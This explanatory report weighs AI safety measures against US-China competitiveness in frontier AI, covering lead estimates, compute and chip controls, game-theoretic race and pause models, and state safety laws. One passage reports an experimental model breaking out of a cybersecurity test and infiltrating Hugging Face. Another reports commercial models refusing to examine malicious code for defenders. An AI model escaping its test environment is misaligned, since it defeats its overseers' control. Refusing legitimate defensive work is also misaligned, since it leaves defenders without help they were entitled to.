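# AI safety measures and national competitiveness in frontier AI development

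## What is being traded against what?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. A few companies build such models, nearly all in the United States and China. The American companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI).

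Governments and AI companies disagree about how a country's competitiveness is affected when its developers test frontier models at length, restrict who may use them, publish information about them or build them more slowly. Some think each of these steps helps rivals. Others think a country that skips them will fall behind because it will lose customers, secrets or public consent. Competitiveness is usually measured by the lead, which is how far one country's best models are ahead of another's, mostly given in months. A decisive lead would be large enough to give its holder lasting military, economic or political advantage. Critics of the whole debate object to its race framing, which means describing AI development as a contest between nations that one side will win.

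### Safety measures and what they cost or bring

A safety measure is any step meant to reduce harm from a model. The most common is testing. In a pre-release review, a government or an outside body tests the model before the developer offers it to users. Some companies also host embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. A developer can also restrict release, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a cyber-capable model, meaning one that can find and exploit software flaws with little or no human help. Disclosure means publishing test results, safety plans or incident reports. Pacing, the most contested measure, means deliberately limiting how fast model capabilities advance, without stopping development.

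Any of these measures can use up a country's money, delay its models or give information to its rivals. Developers pay for evaluators and for the computing used in tests, and they lose sales when their filters turn away legitimate customers. Testing can also delay the release of a finished model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) suggested that more thorough testing at American companies could hide about a month of their real lead, because outsiders date a model from its release, but did not measure the effect. Rivals can learn from a developer's explanation of how a model works or fails, and even from a test score alone they can learn that some ability is now attainable.

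Safety measures may bring trust, security and fewer disasters. A bank or a foreign government will build on a supplier's model only if it expects the model to behave well and stay available. Alvin Wang Graylin of Stanford and Jon Rosenwasser, a former US intelligence budget official, make this point central to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026), where they argue that national success will depend on how widely and safely AI spreads through industry. Security means both protecting models from theft and keeping attackers from using their hacking abilities. OpenAI had a small disaster in the summer of 2026, when an experimental model broke out of a cybersecurity test and infiltrated Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

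Hugging Face's staff first asked commercial American models to analyze the attack. Those models refused to examine some of the malicious code, so the company switched to a Chinese model that it could run itself, according to Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. The restriction that makes an American model harder for attackers to misuse also prevented a defender from using it, and a Chinese developer gained the user.

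### Four fronts of competition

Competitiveness, then, has more than one part. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, divides the contest between the United States and China into four fronts:

- Intelligence: which countries develop the most capable models.
- Domestic adoption: which countries put AI to best use in their own companies and public bodies.
- Global distribution: whose chips, models and services the rest of the world runs on.
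- Resilience: which countries stay politically stable through the economic change that AI brings.

Anthropic ranks intelligence first because it expects model capability to drive both military change and market demand. But it concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster at home and selling cheap, subsidized AI abroad. Anthropic has a stake in this dispute, since it competes with Chinese developers and argues in the paper for tighter chip controls. Its list is still useful, because many disagreements over whether a measure "hurts competitiveness" arise when people have different fronts in mind.

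The restricted release of Mythos Preview, for example, kept a very capable product off the general market, which held back adoption and distribution. It did not reduce American intelligence in Anthropic's sense, since the company still had the model. The partners also used the model for defense, and Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month with its help than in all of 2025. Disclosure can have the opposite effect, helping adoption by winning customers' trust but narrowing the lead in intelligence by giving rivals hints. Any full assessment also has to add theft and accidents, which do not fit well under any of the four headings because Anthropic's "resilience" concerns the economic transition.

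### Compute, export controls, open weights and distillation

Compute means the advanced chips that developers use to train and run models, and the processing those chips supply. Model capability has risen with training compute for more than a decade. Running a finished model for customers, called inference, also takes compute, so a country short of chips can run fewer copies of the models it builds.

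Export controls are legal limits on supplying listed technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. The United States uses them to keep the best AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. Chinese companies have partly worked around the limits by renting American chips in other countries. Since November 19, 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required licenses for large-scale access of this kind, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). In June 2026, the United States also applied export controls to AI models for the first time.

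An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Anyone can then run or alter the model. Developers usually keep the training data and code private, so "open source" is a loose name for these models. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can remove its safeguards, and the developer can neither prevent this nor withdraw the model later. Most of the leading Chinese models have been open-weight, while the strongest American ones are closed.

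In distillation, a developer puts a very large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers to copy the stronger model's abilities. This saves much of the cost of developing those abilities from scratch. American companies try to detect and block it. Distillation also makes it harder to say who is ahead, because part of a follower's capability may come from the leader.

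### How far apart are the best models?

Most published figures for the lead are backward-looking and give the time since the leading country first had a model as good as the other country's best one today. A forward-looking figure is a forecast of how long the trailing country will need to reach the leader's present level, and it is usually longer.

The US government tests models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which uses a statistical method called item response theory. This method estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from the record of which models solved which tasks. On CAISI's scale, every 400 extra points of ability multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. To measure how far a model lags, evaluators can look up when the best American model had the same score. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026, about eight months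 behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so the lag was about six months.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by the research organization Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, on one scale. Each benchmark has a difficulty D, the capability at which a model would score 50%, and a slope s, which describes how sharply scores rise around that point. A model of capability C should score about 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))), and its index value is the C that best fits all its scores. Using this index, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

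Estimates of China's lag behind the U.S. varied most for Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced on July 16, 2026. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* gave the lowest figure. Within days of the release, the analyst scaling01 calculated a lag of about 1.5 months on the index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis and 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary ECI score. The choice of tests explains much of the difference, since agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3 was strong at coding. scaling01 also forecast that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after its release, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months.

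Other sources give the gap as a percentage difference in scores, which tends to sound smaller. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7% in the spring, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6% for June, compared with an average of 10% to 15% over the preceding year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave around 3% and called it the lowest on record. These percentages do not convert into months, and they shrink when strong models all score near the top of an easy test. In CAISI's results, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming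 language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

Private tests also have the advantage that no developer can have trained on the questions. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. When CAISI ran its own software test, it found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

The gap also varies by field. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American testing bodies had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so with an average of 20. Someone who cares mainly about cyberattacks would have judged the American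 lead in July to be much larger than the general rankings suggested.

These comparisons use only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from late February 2026, six weeks before the partners did, and companies may hold back stronger models for longer. Release dates therefore probably understate the American lead, though outsiders cannot say by how much.

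Since the summer, most signs have pointed to a wider gap. Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July but ninth by mid-September, after new American releases, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). In late November The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Z.ai had fallen behind schedule with its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because American defenses against distillation had improved. Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost all its overseas compute. A day later, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) projected that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, though the delays are recent. For models released by the summer of 2026, the best-supported estimate is a lag of roughly four to eight months on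 broad indexes. The claim of near parity depends heavily on one model and on tests that suited it.

Even a precise estimate of how far Chinese models trail American ones would describe only present conditions. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation and other channels. A country could be six months behind while relying mainly on either source, but a slowdown by the leader would affect it very differently in each case.

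### The gap in compute

The gap is much larger in compute. Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and analysts use it as a proxy for what China can make without foreign help. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and that Nvidia, the American market leader, will produce 5.9 million. Because the chips differ greatly in power, Epoch AI also converts these totals into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.6 per chip, and Nvidia's to 23 million, or nearly four per chip.

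That puts Huawei below 4% of Nvidia's output, or 6% at the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip, which Chinese factories cannot yet make in quantity. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Anthropic's paper cites a similar analysis, with 4% for 2026 and 2% for 2027. All these figures compare the chips' theoretical performance. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's real performance is probably lower still because its software is less mature, although Huawei partly compensates by linking more chips into one system.

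Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* collects figures on the compute each country has accumulated, a broader measure than a single year's production, from customs records and estimates of domestic production. Of the AI compute delivered worldwide since 2022, 72% ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. That ratio of roughly seven to one is smaller than the ratio of about 25 to one between Nvidia's and Huawei's production in a single year, because China's stock includes foreign chips, some imported legally and some smuggled. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute, but the plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figures count chips by location, so China's share excludes those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Anthropic gives a ratio of 11 to one, but this is a forecast that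 assumes Washington tightens its restrictions.

Observers disagree about how developers with so much less compute stay within months of the leaders. Anthropic credits Chinese talent, but also distillation and loopholes in the chip controls, and concludes that closing those routes would widen the gap. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue nearly the opposite, that the controls pushed Chinese developers to build cheaper and more self-sufficient systems and then give them away.

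### Who uses whose models

Chinese developers do best on some measures of use. OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers send requests to many companies' models, and it measures traffic in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. In August, seven of its ten most-used models were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report cited by Hall. Low prices are a large part of these models' appeal.

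OpenRouter covers only part of the market, however. It misses people who use ChatGPT or Claude through the companies' own apps, and businesses that buy directly from a developer. It also misses anyone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, so some use of Chinese models goes uncounted. Revenue gives a very different picture. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that China's six leading AI firms together earned about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. But revenue is a poor guide to the reach of models that anyone may download for free. A safety measure that leads price-conscious developers to switch to foreign models may therefore barely reduce American revenue but considerably weaken the country's influence over what the rest of the world builds on.

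## Why might rivalry push safety down?

The size of a country's lead may also affect how carefully it develops AI. A country that is well ahead can hold a model back for testing and stay in front, but one that is barely ahead may lose first place by doing so. Philosophers and economists have studied this pressure with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor can do better by changing only its own. Some of their models end in a reckless race and others in a shared pause, and a few assumptions account for most of the difference.

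### How a lead can buy safety

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), which models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c and picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

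A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Enmity, e, ranges from 0 (the team does not care who wins) to 1 (the team finds a rival's win as bad as a disaster).

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it has to consider what the follower might do:

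- If the follower lets the leader win at safety s, the follower expects s(1 − e).
- If the follower wants to win, it must cut its own safety below s − Δ, and it then expects slightly less than s − Δ.

The follower has no reason to cut its safety as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader can therefore stay in front with a safety level of Δ/e, or with full safety if Δ/e is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and extend it to any number of teams by measuring Δ between the top two. Δ/e is an upper limit, because if the follower takes fewer precautions than the formula assumes, the leader must also take fewer to stay in front.

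If e = 0.5 and the lead is 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. The follower's expected payoff is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it lets the leader win and at most 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 if it tries to get ahead, so it gains nothing by trying. A lead of 0.4 raises the leader's safety to 0.8 and cuts the risk to 20%. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader takes every precaution. This is the formal argument that a larger lead can increase safety, though whether real leaders use their leads this way is an empirical question.

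The result depends on how much safety slows a team. If a unit of safety slowed a team by only half a unit, the same algebra would give the leader a safety level of 2Δ/e, so at e = 0.5 a lead of 0.2 would produce a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4. If safety didn't slow teams at all, every team would choose full safety. The result depends equally on e, how much the winner takes. At e = 1, a lead of 0.2 leaves an 80% risk of disaster, while at e = 0.2 the same lead is enough for full safety.

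### What competitors know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge of capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. A leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its safety to stay in front. Suppose two teams have e = 1 and chance sets each team's capability between 0 and 2. The paper's formulas then give a disaster risk of zero when neither team knows any capability, even its own, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when each knows both.

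In the model in "Racing to the Precipice", the risk of disaster is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, but it is not always highest when they know everyone's. The model uses e for enmity, where 0 means a team doesn't mind a rival winning and 1 means it considers that as bad as a disaster. With two teams, e = 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the risk is zero when teams know no capabilities, 56% when each knows only its own, and 42% when all are known. More competitors raise the risk when all capabilities are known: in the same example, going from two teams to five raises it from 42% to 67%.

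Each team in the model chooses its safety level once and cannot react to what the others do. Knowing more about the other teams can therefore show a team that a rival is close, but it cannot help anyone enforce a promise. Openness looks better in models that unfold over time.

### Safety as a prisoner's dilemma

People who doubt that countries can slow down often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model this dilemma for two countries. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) In their model, a country's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures how much the rivalry matters. They assume that work on alignment,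 which means making AI do what people intend, slows the growth of capability. Each country therefore cuts alignment to the lowest level it can tolerate.

For example, if careful development gives a capability of 3, hasty development gives 4, and ψ = 1, two careful countries each score 3 − 3 = 0. If one switches to hasty development, it scores 1 and the other scores −1. If both switch, each scores 0 again, but with less safety.

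The formula largely assumes its conclusion because it leaves out the possibility of disaster. In the formula, each country gains from haste even if ψ is zero and it ignores its rival. Catalini and colleagues defend the omission by arguing that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while misaligned AI is a future one. Some governments may think this way, but the argument does not show that they would be right to do so.

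The assumption that alignment slows capability may also be wrong, partly for reasons in the same paper. Catalini and colleagues argue that AI agents contribute their full economic value only where people can check their work, and that companies that must pay for failures will compete on how much of that work they can insure. If a country's strength also depended on AI work that can be checked and insured, alignment would add to usable capability and the dilemma would disappear.

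### Why a shared disaster may not stop the race

It might seem that a country would hold back once it counted the cost of a disaster. That does not follow if the disaster would hit both countries whoever built the AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models such a case, and *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) sets out the payoffs:

- The leader gets (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I.
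- The follower gets SπV − (1 − π)D.

Each country wants to go first once leading is worth more to it than following. The term for the loss from a disaster, D, is the same whether a country leads or follows, so it cancels out. The condition becomes V > I/((1 − 2S)π), where V is the value of the prize, S is the follower's share of it, π is the probability that the AI is safe, and I is the investment.

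With I = 1, S = 0.2, π = 0.8 and D = 20, the countries start racing once the prize is worth 2.1, but even the winner can expect to gain only if it is worth more than 7.8. Between those values, both countries race even though they expect to end up worse off. Raising D, the harm from a disaster, to 100 raises the second threshold to 32.8 but leaves the first at 2.1. A worse disaster therefore widens the range of prize values over which both countries race at an expected loss, without making them less likely to race.

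Sharing the prize has a much stronger effect. If the follower's share rises from 0.2 to 0.45, with D at 20, racing starts at 12.5 and brings an expected gain from 11.4, so neither country races at an expected loss. The model also assumes two identical players and a fixed rate of safety learning, so a country cannot make its AI safer by investing more in safety.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* for firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In their model, firms above a critical market size race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending toward speed, so a merger can sometimes reduce the danger.

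### When restraint can last

Real competitors can watch each other and change course. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each change speed at any moment, anywhere from a standstill to full speed. They think the results may also apply to the United States and China. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g, a fraction of full speed. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm stays within what safety knowledge covers. Beyond that point, each unit of time carries a chance of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

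A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. What happens depends on the effective hazard, roughly an average over the course of a race:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race and cannot sustain a permanent slowdown.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing regardless of the danger is not.

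The lower cutoff is the profit growth each firm gives up when both slow to the safe speed, and the upper cutoff is the growth a firm gives up by slowing alone. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, two tied firms each earn 0.40 per unit of initial profit if both slow down and 0.345 if both race. But a firm with a small lead earns only 0.340 if it slows down while its rival races, then speeds up again once the rival catches up. Neither firm wants to slow first, although both would gain if they slowed together.

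Rivalry creates this trap. If β were zero, the two cutoffs would coincide, leaving no middle range. A larger β lowers the first cutoff and leaves the second unchanged, which widens the range in which firms can get stuck in a race that hurts both.

A lead has a different effect here than in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In the pacing equilibrium, a leader whose technology is not too far beyond safety knowledge gives up its lead for the sake of safety. It slows or stops until the follower catches up, and the two then advance together. If safety knowledge is far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing.

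Hidden progress makes restraint harder. If firms reveal their models only after a lag L, a cheating firm can speed up unnoticed and gain a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival responds. With g = 0.5, the six weeks that Anthropic had Mythos Preview to itself would be worth three weeks of full-speed progress. In the middle range of hazard, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator who tracks internal models could shorten the lag.

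Monitoring can also backfire. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can stop only once, and permanently. Suppose a further step would raise a firm's profits by 2% but carries a 3% risk of ending them. The firm would stop if it knew its rival would stop too. If each firm learns immediately when the other stops, in every equilibrium they stop developing the technology by the point where the risk exceeds the gain. If they learn very slowly, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and racing forever makes disaster certain.

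The two economists then assume each firm suspects that its rival will never stop. If that suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are rational. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop at once or race until disaster. Faster detection can then do harm, because it tempts each firm to wait until it has seen the other stop. Early stopping breaks down as a result, and returns only if detection becomes faster still. Framing AI development as a race matters in this model, because a government convinced that its rival will never slow down has good reason to race, and so does a rival that believes the same of it.

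### How much of the pressure comes from the contest?

These models show why competitors might race, but not how strong each motive is. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure the motives for three AI companies in one country. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its compute to use for making models more capable. Safety research continues throughout, so a slower company reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge.

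Gan asks how much danger another month of delay must remove before a company accepts it. The measure is cumulative hazard, the monthly hazards added together. A company in the race accepts the month only if it cuts cumulative hazard by 0.083, or 8.3% a month, which has three parts:

- Discounting accounts for 0.25%, because companies prefer to earn money sooner.
- The shared hazard accounts for 0.50%, because each company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds.
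- The contest accounts for 7.5%, because an earlier arrival improves a company's chance of winning the commercial prize. A year's head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

If one rule set the same pace for all three companies to maximize their joint payoff, it would require only 0.25%, because one of them wins the prize at any pace. The next table shows the outcomes when Gan removes the motives one at a time. The 37 months in the second row come from the paper's formula for arrival dates.

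| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger that its own research adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| The prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the pace | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between a race and a common rule if it is removed first, but only 39% if the shared hazard has already been removed, because each motive amplifies the other. The average is 65%. These figures assume that a full-speed race carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the chance is 25%, the contest's average share falls to 44%, and the shared hazard accounts for more of the gap.

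These sizes are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research and set the strength of the contest to produce that figure, so the 7.5% is the part that discounting and shared hazard could not explain. The companies' payoffs also leave out revenue from customers during the race, which probably explains why the common rule cuts capability research almost to zero.

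A more robust finding is that companies partly offset safety requirements that don't limit their speed. When Gan raises safety research from 5% to 25% of every company's compute, the companies increase capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk still falls from 75% to 54%, but the same safety effort under a common rule would reduce it to 4%. Restraint by a single company achieves 27% of what a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partially.

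In Gan's account, companies stop racing if they all publish their capability findings at once, because none can then get ahead. They slow to the pace set by the common rule. However, Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the same findings.

The case for delay also depends on safety research making progress. When Gan sets that progress to zero, waiting only prolongs exposure to dangerous models, and even a common rule would not slow development.

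### Could self-interest lead to a moratorium?

The American Enterprise Institute has objected that a pause by the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) answer in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a moratorium on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people in nearly every economically relevant field) could serve each country's own interests. Their analysis differs from earlier work mainly by allowing a disaster to be much worse than losing the race.

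In the model, two countries each choose to race or pause. A win by a country that raced carries a 15% risk of disaster, and a win by one that paused carries none. Each country values its own safe win at 1, its rival's safe win at 1 − W, and a disaster at −C. W, the winner's advantage, is similar to enmity in the 2013 model, where C was effectively zero. Racing against a country that has paused improves the odds of winning, most of all when σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, is small.

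If its rival pauses, a country should pause too when C is at least (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1, where exp is the exponential function and q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A similar formula gives the higher C at which a country should pause even if its rival races. For two equally capable countries (q = 0.5), the formulas give these values:

| Assumptions | C at which a joint pause becomes stable | C at which pausing is best whatever the rival does |
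|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7), σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all (W = 1), more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, both countries race if the harm from a disaster is less than 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each country prefers to match the other, so the outcome depends on trust. Above 8.9 times, both pause without any agreement. If winning brought no advantage, or if cutting safety gained no speed, the thresholds would fall to −1, and both countries would pause even if a disaster were no worse than defeat in a winner-takes-all race.

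The outcome can differ when one country is ahead. If its lead is 0.2, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, it wins 88% of the time when both countries make the same choice. For values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". The lead makes the leader more careful, as in the 2013 model, but it leaves the follower with little to lose by racing.

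The model refutes the claim that racing is always in a country's interest, but it gives weaker support for an actual moratorium. When both countries pause in the model, one of them still wins, without any risk of disaster, so the "pause" is closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to a ban. The model also assumes that the countries choose only once and agree on how bad a disaster would be. Roussel and colleagues believe that governments' estimates of that harm are rising, citing experts' open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. These are indirect evidence of how leaders in Washington or Beijing would weigh a disaster against losing the race.

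### How long could a joint pause hold?

Even two governments that wanted a pause would have to worry about secret development. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. The paper adopts the AI Futures Project's assumption that the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. This requires diffusion to supply 81% of the follower's progress at the start. The follower slows down as the gap closes because there is less left to copy. A follower that was six months behind but had as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. In this model, catch-up time can therefore differ by several months depending on how much of their progress Chinese developers make themselves and how much they get from the United States.

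During a joint pause both countries keep adding compute, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumed development could reach the frozen frontier. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time shrinks from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months after two years. This leaves the other country less time to notice and respond, so deterring cheating requires closer monitoring, which after 18.9 months costs more than the pause is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out a pause from the start. If both countries also commit to verified safety research, the pause can last 25.5 months. Racing remains an equilibrium throughout, so the countries may never agree to a pause even when one is possible.

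The exact dates depend on assumed costs and payoffs, but the mechanism requires only growing compute and imperfect inspection. Gan's model also suggests that some safety rules that bind only the leading country reduce the risk from its AI but increase the risk to the world if the follower keeps racing. A monthly ceiling on risk, for example, slows the leader most in the late, dangerous part of the takeoff, which gives the follower time to catch up when both countries' AI models are most powerful.

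## What do safety rules cost the leading country?

In the United States, most complaints that safety rules hurt competitiveness are about three state laws on frontier models. These laws mainly require companies to write, publish and follow safety plans.

### What the state laws require

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York finalized its RAISE Act in March 2026, and Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and place their heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

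California's SB 53, which the legal database AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The developer writes its own framework but is legally required to follow it. It must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

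The laws differ mainly in their deadlines, audits and fines. The New York details come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, and the Illinois details come from *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
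| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

None of the three laws requires a company to get approval before releasing a model, and the company may publish its transparency report on release day. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor checks the company's compliance once a year. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold.

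Much of this work is not new. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily. According to the Daily Herald, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. This suggests they expected to manage the cost, although they can absorb fixed costs more easily than most developers.

### Alexander's estimate of 1% to 2%

The blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of these rules in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025). He guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, spend $5 million and $15 million a year. He assumed that a large company would spend $25 million on similar work and that OpenAI's GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most 0.1% to the training cost. People at AI companies told him that complexity,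 staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1% in all. He added another 1% for the rules he expected next: outside audits and chips that report their location.

Alexander says the United States has ten times as much compute as China. If safety rules make training 2% more expensive, the same budget buys about 2% less training, and the ratio falls from 10 to 9.8. Epoch AI puts the ratio for installed compute at about seven to one, which would fall to 6.9.

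His figures can also be used to express the cost as time, because he equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. If every doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, a 2% cost uses up 0.86% of that lead (log(1.02)/log(10)), or three to six days. A 10% cost would use up 15 to 30 days.

Alexander argues that chip policy matters far more than safety rules. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of the compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if smuggling stopped and ten times as much if it continued, but only about twice as much if Washington allowed sales of advanced chips. By the same conversion, a drop in that ratio from ten to two would set the United States back eight to 17 months, about 80 times as much as the 2% rise in training costs would.

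The weakest number in Alexander's estimate is the cost of GPT-6. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 and $1 billion to $3 billion in late 2027. Alexander's $25 million for testing would be 2.5% of a $1 billion training run, rather than the 0.1% he gives. But the $25 million pays for a year of testing, so it is fairer to compare it with a year of spending on compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, $25 million is 0.11% of a year's spending. Alexander's percentage therefore holds up for a large company, even though he probably overestimated the cost of a single model.

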